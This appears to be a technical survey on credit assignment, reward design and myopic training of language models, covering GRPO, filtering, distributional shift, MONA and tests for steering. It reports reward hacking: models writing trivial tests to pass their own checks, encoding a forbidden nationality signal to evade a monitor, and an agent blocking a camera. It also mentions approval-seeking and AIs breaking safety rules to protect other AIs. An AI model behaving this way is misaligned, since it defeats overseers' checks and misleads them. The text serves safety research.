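Later researchers doubted that the reward had much to do with such improvements. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English transformer with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

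Individual updates with a constant reward still change the model, even though their average gradient is zero. In the two-token example without a baseline, a constant reward of 1 raises z by 0.4 in 60% of draws and lowers it by 0.6 in the other 40%. Each update makes the sampled token more likely, and in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens the samples are mostly tokens to which the model already gives high probability. Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect. In their translation model, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82, so the probabilities had become more concentrated.

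They also simulated how long REINFORCE takes to make the right token the model's first choice. It usually succeeded if that token started as the second choice and usually failed if it started lower. When the translation model's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that much depends on whether the model has anything left to learn from the reward. When they trained on the same text that the model had already learned from, even the best method gained only about half a point of BLEU. They then took a model trained on one collection of translations and adapted it to another, the subtitles of talks. A constant reward gained at most 0.1 points there, but informative rewards gained several:

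| Training on the new text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| The same, with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Teacher forcing on the reference translations | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled outputs for the same input sentence and shifts probability towards the better ones. It did best of the reward-based methods, although Choshen and colleagues had shown that it does not exactly maximise the expected reward. Teacher forcing did better still, so a developer with good reference texts for a task like this should train on them first. Rewards are more useful when judging an answer is easier than writing one.

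### Human feedback, verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. The language model Mellum 2 was trained with verifiable rewards because a program could check the answers to every prompt in its training set. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this avoided the need for a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the gradient.

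PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains another network, the critic, to predict the reward from each prefix, and uses its predictions as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the critic with a comparison between answers:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that study.
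2. A reward model or a program scores each answer.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage as its weight. Clipping limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability, and a KL penalty restrains drift from the starting model.

If one answer out of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. This is one reason to use large groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use for PPO.

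The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer.

The doubts about sharpening returned with these models. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several of the model's answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The model seems to have become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without gaining the ability to solve new problems.

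Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing how often a model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. They used a single competition problem about counting the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. They fine-tuned one model on the right answer, so that it often solved the problem, and trained another against that answer, so that it never did. They compared rewarding only the final answer with also rewarding five intermediate steps.

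| Starting model | Before | Final-answer reward | Reward for steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never produces. The middle row supports this. The last row does not show the same for behaviour that the model never produces, although the model in that row did learn to earn part of the reward for steps. Clay and colleagues wrote the steps for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem, so the result shows what such rewards can do under ideal conditions.

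Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved the score of a Qwen model that already had strong mathematical habits, but a similar experiment with OLMo 3 cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues explain both results by sharpening, in which training makes the answers a model already favours more likely. This helps only if those answers are right. A developer can therefore check whether a model learned anything from a reward by comparing the results with those from a random or constant reward on the same prompts.

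### What sets the reach of credit

A reward can influence an early token only if both fall in the same episode and the software includes that reward in the token's weight. Some settings that appear to control this only affect the noise.

| Setting | Effect on how far credit reaches |
|---|---|
| Counting only later rewards instead of the whole return | None |
| Discount factor γ | Later rewards count less with every step |
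| λ in advantage estimation | None, if the critic is accurate |
| Where the episode ends | No credit passes the end |
| KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward | No credit for later drift, full credit for the reward |

The whole return weights every token by all the rewards in the episode, including those that came before it. Reward-to-go drops the earlier rewards, which add nothing to the gradient on average. The two are identical when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses reward-to-go when a reward model scores each reasoning step, so a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

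Discounting multiplies a reward received k steps later by γᵏ. A reward 500 tokens away counts for 0.7% of its value with γ = 0.99 and 61% with γ = 0.999. GRPO with a final reward does not discount, so the first token of a long answer gets the same weight as the last.

A discount factor of zero in a configuration file doesn't prove that training is myopic, because the discount may apply to only some of the rewards and penalties. Li and colleagues combine a reward for the finished text with a penalty for diverging from a teacher, and they discount only the penalty. At γ = 0, a token gets no credit for later divergence but full credit for the final reward.

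The parameter λ is easy to misread in the opposite direction. PPO usually computes a token's advantage from the critic's one-step surprises:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(prefix after token t) − V(prefix before token t)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

V is the critic's forecast of future reward. At λ = 0, only δₜ is left, but it still accounts for rewards beyond the next step because it includes this forecast. In the two-token example, an accurate critic forecasts 0.6 at the start, 1 after *a* and 0 after *b*. With γ = 1, δ₁ is 0.4 for *a* and −0.6 for *b*, the same weights that REINFORCE used. Setting γ to 0 removes these weights, because no reward arrives at the first token.

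*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses λ = 0 to train models that call tools. It splits an episode into segments and credits each one for how much it changed the critic's forecast, so chance events in later segments don't affect the estimate. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) uses the term "backup depth" for how far back reward information travels through the sequence. A small backup depth can slow learning, since the critic has to pass the information back step by step, but early choices can still get credit eventually.

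*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that spreading one final reward evenly over all tokens turns the problem into a contextual bandit, in which the model takes a single action, the whole response, and gets a single reward. This fairly describes how little GRPO distinguishes between tokens, since a pointless sentence in a correct solution gets as much credit as the crucial step. But the training is still not consequence-blind, because in the two-token example *a* becomes more likely when *c* follows it, even though both tokens get the same weight.

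Reinforcement learning assigns credit only within an episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) contrasts models rewarded for a single response with agents that act over many turns and are rewarded only when the task ends. A single-response episode ends before the user's next message, so the response gets no reward that depends on that message. In a multi-turn episode, credit can pass from the final result back through tool outputs and other people's messages to the agent's first words. Clay and colleagues note that a conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in the best-known successes of reinforcement learning in games.

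Developers can also use one discount factor for tokens within a turn and another for the step to the next turn. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) does this to train language models on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. If the factor between turns were zero, the choice made in one turn would get no credit for payoffs in the next.

### Where the KL penalty goes

The reference model for a KL penalty is usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to

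p_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

In the two-token example with the original model as the reference, this gives q ≈ 0.80 at β = 1, 0.92 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far training shifts the model towards tokens with better consequences, but no finite penalty eliminates the shift.

RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so a token's weight includes the model's drift from the reference at later positions. Full distillation similarly includes later mismatches with the teacher in a token's weight. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it at each position with the text held fixed, so the penalty's gradient does not discourage a token for leading into a passage where the model has drifted far from the reference.

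The choice of KL estimate matters as much as where it is used. The plain log-ratio works in the reward. GRPO uses a less noisy estimate in the loss, but when Shah and colleagues put that estimate in the reward instead, training collapsed. In their on-policy experiments, the plain log-ratio in the reward also produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

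### Reinforcement learning in pretraining

The cross-entropy gradient equals a policy gradient in which each episode lasts one token. If the model samples a token with probability p and gets a reward of 1/p when it matches the data and 0 otherwise, the average update equals the teacher-forced one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) starts from this kind of connection and changes the reward, for example by making the reward for a wrong token depend on how highly the model ranks it. The prefix still comes from the data and the episode still ends after one token, so the reward doesn't account for how a token affects later ones.

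*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) makes the episode longer by having the model read a prefix from the data and write a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token. The model gets a reward if its prediction matches the data. *RLP* (2025) also has the model reason before it predicts, but its reward is denser and needs no program to check the answer, so developers can use the method on ordinary web text.

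*Reinforcement Pre-Training* makes a thought more probable if it leads to a better prediction of the next token. The predicted token itself cannot affect later predictions, because the next prefix comes from the data whatever the model predicted. The model therefore learns to choose its thoughts for their effects, but it gets no reward for making the document easier to predict. This would change if the model's predictions became part of the document.

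Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, go further from next-token prediction with a method they call energy-based fine-tuning. The model continues a prefix from the data for eight tokens, several times over. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the real one, into a vector of features φ. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of generated text and those of real text:

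‖E[φ(generated)] − E[φ(real)]‖².

REINFORCE lowers this distance by rewarding each continuation for resembling the real text and penalising it for resembling the model's other continuations. The penalty preserves variety, because without it the model could concentrate on one continuation close to the average.

Feature matching can have an open output route without favouring steering. Suppose the features in the two-token example identify the whole sequence and the second-token probabilities are correct. The loss is then 1.5 × (q − 0.6)², which is lowest when q equals the true frequency, 0.6. The first token still gets credit for what follows it, but only for bringing whole sequences closer to the data. If the features missed some difference between sequences, the loss would not constrain it.

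Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with teacher forcing and verifiable rewards, using models of 1.5 billion parameters for code and 1 billion for translation. For translation, the "verifiable" reward was BLEU, and COMET is a separate measure of translation quality.

| Training | Coding problems solved | Cross-entropy on code | COMET | Cross-entropy on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
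| Teacher forcing | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.725 | 1.670 |

Verifiable rewards made the model better at passing tests and much worse at predicting the dataset's reference solutions, as one would expect when the reward depends only on whether a program works. Feature matching improved both abilities. An initial epoch of teacher forcing raised the reward-trained translation model's COMET score to 0.724, so the gap in translation depends on how training starts. Feature matching is slower per update, and Jelassi and colleagues have tested it only with short continuations and on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

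### Learning to correct mistakes

A reward for the final answer can teach a model to check its work. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 30% of its solutions, checks its work after 10% of those mistakes, and always fixes the mistake when it checks. The expected reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. The gradient on the logit for checking after a mistake is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, which is positive, so training makes checking more common. Teacher forcing on clean solutions gives the model no practice at this, because the prefix never contains its mistake.

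The gradient towards avoiding the mistake is seven times as strong at first, at 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.189, but it falls to 0.021 if the model comes to notice 90% of its mistakes. A mistake that the model always fixes doesn't lower its reward, so training doesn't push the model to avoid it. GRPO gives a mistake and its correction the same positive weight when both are in a single answer. Only the comparison with other answers shows that mistakes lower the chance of success.

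The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive. The thinking models that stayed accurate after a history full of wrong answers were trained with reinforcement learning, though their software also removed old reasoning from the input. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* lists self-critique and self-correction among the patterns that reasoning before a prediction can involve, but the list does not measure how often they help. The results on rare behaviour also imply that a final-answer reward cannot reinforce checking in a model that never checks its work, so developers may first have to teach checking through examples.

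### When the reward and the goal differ

Rewards for whole texts also encourage unintended strategies. In the two-token example, the model ends up writing only *a* followed by *c*. This earns the full reward every time, but the model no longer writes the texts that used to make up 40% of its output. If the designer wanted realistic text that also scored well, training has failed despite the full reward.

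Training a model to improve on one measure of summary quality can lower its score on another, as an early experiment with MIXER showed. Ranzato and colleagues trained one version of a summarisation model on ROUGE-2 and another on BLEU. The ROUGE-2 version improved on ROUGE-2 but scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the teacher-forced model's 8.16. The BLEU version scored 9.32 on BLEU.

Clay and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem when they trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Rewarding any response that contains the quotation encourages rambling, since a longer response has more chances to include it, so they added a length penalty. They also tried rewarding near misses. With this softer reward, a model that had already learned the quotation did worse at producing it exactly than one trained on the strict reward, because close approximations already received most of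 the softer reward.

The translation model that Jelassi and colleagues trained with BLEU as the reward often began with a reasonable translation, then drifted into a list of language names and further translations. Extra words should lower BLEU, so the drift may reflect damage to the model's general abilities rather than exploitation of the reward. Bad output after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that a model is exploiting its reward.

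The refusal experiment by Strauss and colleagues is better evidence that crediting tokens for their later effects can cause such behaviour. Their student model refused nearly all the harmless requests only when its early tokens got credit for how closely its later output would match the teacher.

In that experiment, the only later inputs were the student's own words. An agent's later inputs also include test results, error messages and replies from people, and a reward at the end of the task credits the agent for influencing all of them. If a person's approval determines the reward, training can favour doing the work well, but also saying whatever makes the person approve.

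## Checking a whole training pipeline for myopia

Most models go through several stages of training. Because of the data route, checking such a pipeline for myopia means reading the loss at each stage and also finding out how the developer chose the training text and the version of the model to keep.

*CUA-Master* (2026) describes such a pipeline for agents that operate a computer. The developers repeatedly fine-tune a model on runs that passed a check, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards for the results of its actions. The fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-token loss, which does not reflect why a run is in the training set.

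### The stages one by one

The table leaves out the hidden-state route, which is open at every stage unless someone blocks it.

| Stage | Output route | Data route | How far credit for an output reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Closed | Closed | Nowhere |
| Pretraining on text that includes model outputs | Closed | Open if people kept outputs for their effects | As far as those people looked |
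| Fine-tuning on samples selected by outcome | Closed | Open | To the end of what the check covers |
| Distillation, per-token | Closed | Closed if nobody selects responses by outcome | Nowhere |
| Distillation, full gradient | Open | Same as per-token | To the end of the response |
| Reinforcement learning | Open | Open if developers select tasks or runs by outcome | To the end of the episode |
| Choosing among checkpoints | Closed | Open if the score depends on what the outputs led to | As far as the evaluation runs |

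Text written before a model existed cannot reflect that model's influence. Once a corpus includes model outputs, training can favour outputs for their effects, depending on how they were added. Adding a random sample of an earlier model's text doesn't do this, although the next model learns to reproduce that text, including any errors and biases.

Model text on the web is unlikely to be a random sample of model output, since people tend to share answers that impressed them and code that ran. In the two-token example, suppose half of a new corpus is the original data, where 60% of sequences start with *a*. The other half is model text, but people kept only the sequences ending in *c*, all of which start with *a*. Then 80% of sequences in the new corpus start with *a*, and a teacher-forced model will learn that frequency.

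For distillation, the check should include the teacher's training too, since the student can copy far-sighted behaviour from its teacher.

Choosing the checkpoint whose users return most often can reward a model for the effects of its outputs across weeks of conversations. Choosing by loss on fixed human text avoids this, because the model's outputs can't change the text. A single choice among 16 checkpoints carries at most four bits of information about what worked, far less than the rewards from thousands of episodes. The selection pressure grows if developers repeat the process and train further from each chosen checkpoint.

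### How filtering rewards consequences

Suppose a model with parameters θ₀ writes many sequences, and a check gives each sequence y a score R(y) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The developer keeps those that pass. If Z is the share that pass, a kept sequence has probability

p(y; θ₀) × R(y) / Z.

Teacher forcing on the kept sequences raises their average log-probability. Writing E₀ for the average over everything that the original model writes, the update points in the direction

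E₀[R(y) ∇ log p(y; θ)] / Z.

When fine-tuning begins, θ equals θ₀, so this is an average over the model's own samples. The numerator is then the REINFORCE gradient, and the whole expression equals

∇E[R(y)] / Z.

The first update therefore points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest, although no gradient passes through the sampling. Keeping or discarding a whole sequence replaces the weight that REINFORCE would put on each token, so an early token gains probability because of what followed it.

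In the two-token example, if the check keeps only sequences that end in *c*, they all start with *a*, so the teacher-forcing gradient on the logit of *a* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The policy gradient for the same reward was 0.24, and dividing it by the success rate of 0.6 also gives 0.4. With enough training on the kept sequences, the model would always write *a* first.

The match with REINFORCE is exact only at the start, because the samples come from the original model and the parameters soon move away from it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this kind of fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence to a fixed target. A perfect fit would give a model that writes only passing sequences, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

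Repeating the procedure can strengthen the selection when success partly depends on chance. Suppose an agent's task always succeeds after action *a* but only half the time after *b*, because of how an outside program responds. If each round trains on only the successful runs and fits them perfectly, the odds of *a* double every round, so a probability of 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. *CUA-Master* starts each round from the same base checkpoint and adds the new runs to the old ones. Restarting limits parameter drift, but the data still reflect earlier selection.

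*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a model's correct answers as an implicit form of reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) counts STaR, ReST and ReST-EM among these methods and attributes their stability to leaving out incorrect answers. The log-probability of an incorrect answer can fall without limit, whereas that of a correct answer can't rise above zero.

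Developers also call the procedure rejection sampling. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is among the most widely used and least documented methods for training on preferences, and it can follow instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A report that lists only "supervised fine-tuning" therefore doesn't establish whether the stage was consequence-blind, which depends on who or what wrote the examples and how the developer chose them.

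Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested how much this kind of selection achieves in practice. The study used a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with a single whole-number answer, and gave filtering and GRPO the same prompts and the same answer checker. These results are for 73 prompts that the model could sometimes solve:

| Training | Times the samples came from an updated model | Accuracy on new problems |
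|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% |
| Filtering, one round | 0 | 66.9% |
| Filtering, three rounds | 2 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | At every one of 300 steps | 77.8% |

One round of filtering did not improve the accuracy of the model's most probable answers. Three rounds recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage. GRPO also learns from failed answers and gets no signal from prompts that the model always solves. Filtering keeps every answer that passes, and most of those are for easy prompts. On a set of prompts with mixed difficulty, only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers were for hard prompts.

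Filtering and reinforcement learning can thus differ greatly in how strongly they reward the same thing. The study covers only one artificial task and one model, so the 30% figure may not apply to other pipelines.

### Hidden incentives to change the data

Models that learn while in use can also affect their future data directly. A system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by learning its readers' habits, or by changing the readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive for it hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if training can find and exploit it.

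In two small tests, a learner can gain later by doing worse now. In the first, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but lowers it later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

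| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that optimises only the current reward should defect every time. Ordinary training with a discount factor of zero produced this behaviour.

Then Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. The software regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates still didn't account for the future, but many populations learned to cooperate. In the prediction test, they learned to sacrifice accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict. These failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent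 replacement.

Selecting on results over several steps explains part of this. An agent that has been cooperating starts each step in a better position, so it scores higher and leaves more copies. But populations also failed when selection used the results of only a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so even its latest reward reflects the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

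This correlation can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperation can look better. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, a Q-learning agent settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

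Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so cooperation no longer helps it win the selection. In both tests, context swapping brought unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

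Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, so a remedy that passes a simple test may fail in a more complicated system. In the simulation, recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations affect users, it shows only that the choice of training method can amplify such effects.

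### Limiting credit on purpose

Reinforcement learning does not have to credit an action for everything that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an overseer judges how useful the agent's action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training then maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for that step alone. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

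MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one to earn a reward the designer did not intend. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a reply from its environment. For a language model, a step can be an entire response. Early tokens in a response still get credit for later ones, so MONA is myopic between steps but not between the tokens within a step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on how many of them the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests for the second reward, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its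 programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass the second one back to the tests. The model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. One applicant earned $355 a year more than they spent. When the applicant was Welsh, the rewritten text presented this as a healthy ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this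 way greatly reduced the accuracy of the model's decisions, which confirms that the decisions depended on nationality. The changes had no effect on the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without that information.

The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still conveyed it only indirectly. They suspect that the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

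The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and get twice the reward. An agent that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not.

#### Approval based on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in its summaries. Training still optimized only one step, but the approval now included the consequences of that step.

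They recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing what it led to. Consulting better predictors could let the agent use more strategies, but traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality signal, correctly expect a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve of it. At the extreme, if the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent accordingly, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

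#### Costs and a 2026 follow-up

Training with MONA sacrifices strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which an overseer would probably not have approved because it looked like a mistake to experts, though it turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It still rewards an agent for misleading the overseer about its current action. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

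Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the box-pushing environment with a learned one:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the agent usually failed at the task. It may have avoided hacking only because it had not learned to do much. The learned overseer also relied on a classifier trained to recognise the camera trick, whereas MONA should work even when nobody knows what the hack looks like. It is therefore still unclear whether realistic approval can keep an agent both safe and useful.

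### What consequence-blind training is worth

Consequence-blind training is attractive mainly because it puts no pressure on a model to seek resources or resist shutdown as a means to other goals. This holds even for forms of steering that developers have not thought of and could not detect.

Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal for a disinterested predictor, turn this into a bound. Call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would make a specified harm more likely than a chosen safety limit allows, even after a guardrail blocks outputs that it predicts would be harmful. Then

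probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, with each predictor weighted by its probability at random initialisation. C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

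The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because coordinated harm rarely arises by accident, and C to be modest because training gives no signal towards it. Both expectations are plausible, but the paper does not measure either.

Their rules also cover a model's past effects appearing in later training data. Developers may not reward, rank or select predictors because of the effects of deploying them, and they must choose checkpoints using only the fixed dataset. If they later observe what a prediction led to, they may add that outcome to the data for a new model as an ordinary record.

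#### Imitating people who seek power

A consequence-blind model can still imitate people who seek power. *how llms are and are not myopic* points out that the imitated actions would gain power for the simulated person, not for the model. That distinction offers little protection if the model's text controls a computer.

*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't help with the user's task. If so, training without credit for consequences would not stop the behaviour.

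Bengio and colleagues respond by proposing to train a predictor on records of who asserted what. To explain why someone made an assertion, the predictor would also have to estimate whether it is true. When asked about a fact, it should then give a probability instead of whatever a person might say. This applies to a predictor trained from scratch on relabelled data and does not make an ordinary language model safe. The paper sets out requirements for the relabelling but not a finished procedure.

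#### Goals that training did not ask for

Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic model. A model needs to plan in order to predict skilled planners, and it could come to use that planning for goals of its own. *how llms are and are not myopic* reports that many researchers expect this to happen for sufficiently hard problems. Such a model could predict accurately throughout training and act differently once in use.

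Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-blind training could produce such a model only by accident. They argue that to cause harm repeatedly, the model would have to give wrong answers to many safety questions, and each wrong answer raises the loss. But the loss in their proof covers every possible question, whereas real training covers only a sample. If a model erred only on questions absent from training, its errors would not raise the training loss. The paper leaves the effects of limited data and computing power on accuracy to future work, so this objection remains open.

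#### Predicting oneself

The case for consequence-blindness assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the prediction. Text from an earlier model doesn't break this assumption by itself, since that text is fixed before training starts. The assumption fails when the model predicts its own future behaviour or events that its prediction will influence.

According to *how llms are and are not myopic*, larger models often detect that they are continuing text written by a language model, because generated text differs from human text. A model might then predict its own behavior, and it is unclear what the right prediction would be. In the comments, one reader doubted that models do this unprompted and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Others said they had seen it but offered no measurements.

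Bengio and colleagues deal with self-influence by having the predictor treat each released prediction as an outside action. It estimates what would happen if the system announced a probability of, say, 5%, and no training signal flows back through that announcement. There may still be several fixed points. Because depositors react to a forecast of a bank run, the forecast might be accurate at either 5% or 95%. Separate code then chooses between the fixed points by written criteria that people can inspect, so the choice doesn't depend on a preference hidden in the model, though it still affects the world.

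Consequence-blindness also limits performance. A predictor can in principle imitate any behaviour, but *how llms are and are not myopic* acknowledges that pure imitation may not perform as well as reinforcement learning. In a pipeline like *CUA-Master*'s, the argument for myopia applies at most to the pretraining stage.

### Testing for steering

The two-token example can be used to test training software. A developer trains a small model on two versions of the data, both with *a* as the first token 60% of the time. In the first version, the text after *a* is easy to predict and the text after *b* is hard. The second version reverses this. Under consequence-blind training, the probability of *a* is 0.60 in both versions. If the loss credits the model for what follows its own first token, the probability is about 0.74 in the first version and 0.43 in the second. Using both versions helps rule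 out an ordinary bias towards one token. The test covers the data route only if it includes the pipeline's filtering and checkpoint selection.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* suggests testing finished language models with the prisoner's dilemma from the 2020 experiments. The game is easy to describe in a prompt, but a model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted person. The post therefore recommends fine-tuning over prompting, with the model trained on the game and rewarded for the current step only. Cooperation that persisted after this training would be more worrying. The developer should use a training method that made simple agents defect, since some forms of Q-learning produce cooperation by themselves. A capable model may also recognise the test from its training data and adjust its behaviour. One commenter suggested using an invented language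 to make imitation less likely.

Retraining can show which stage caused a suspicious behaviour. To test a filter, a developer would fine-tune one copy of the model on samples that passed and another on samples drawn at random. Both sets need the same number of samples from each prompt, because filtering also shifts the data towards easy problems. If only the first copy accepts worse immediate results for better later ones, selection by outcome is the likely cause. A developer can test checkpoint selection the same way, by comparing a checkpoint chosen by its results with one chosen by its loss on fixed text.

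The loan experiment suggests two further checks for agents. One is to change a detail that should not matter and see whether later decisions change. The other is to let a frozen model take over after the first step. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning first discovered a hack that worked with a frozen decision-maker, and later a better one that required coordination between the two steps. A drop in reward after this replacement can therefore show that an agent's early actions depend on what it will do later.

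These tests should use a model about as capable as the one being checked. In the simulated recommender, population-based training increased the shift in users only among systems with more than 60% accuracy. A weak model may therefore pass because it has not yet learned to steer users.
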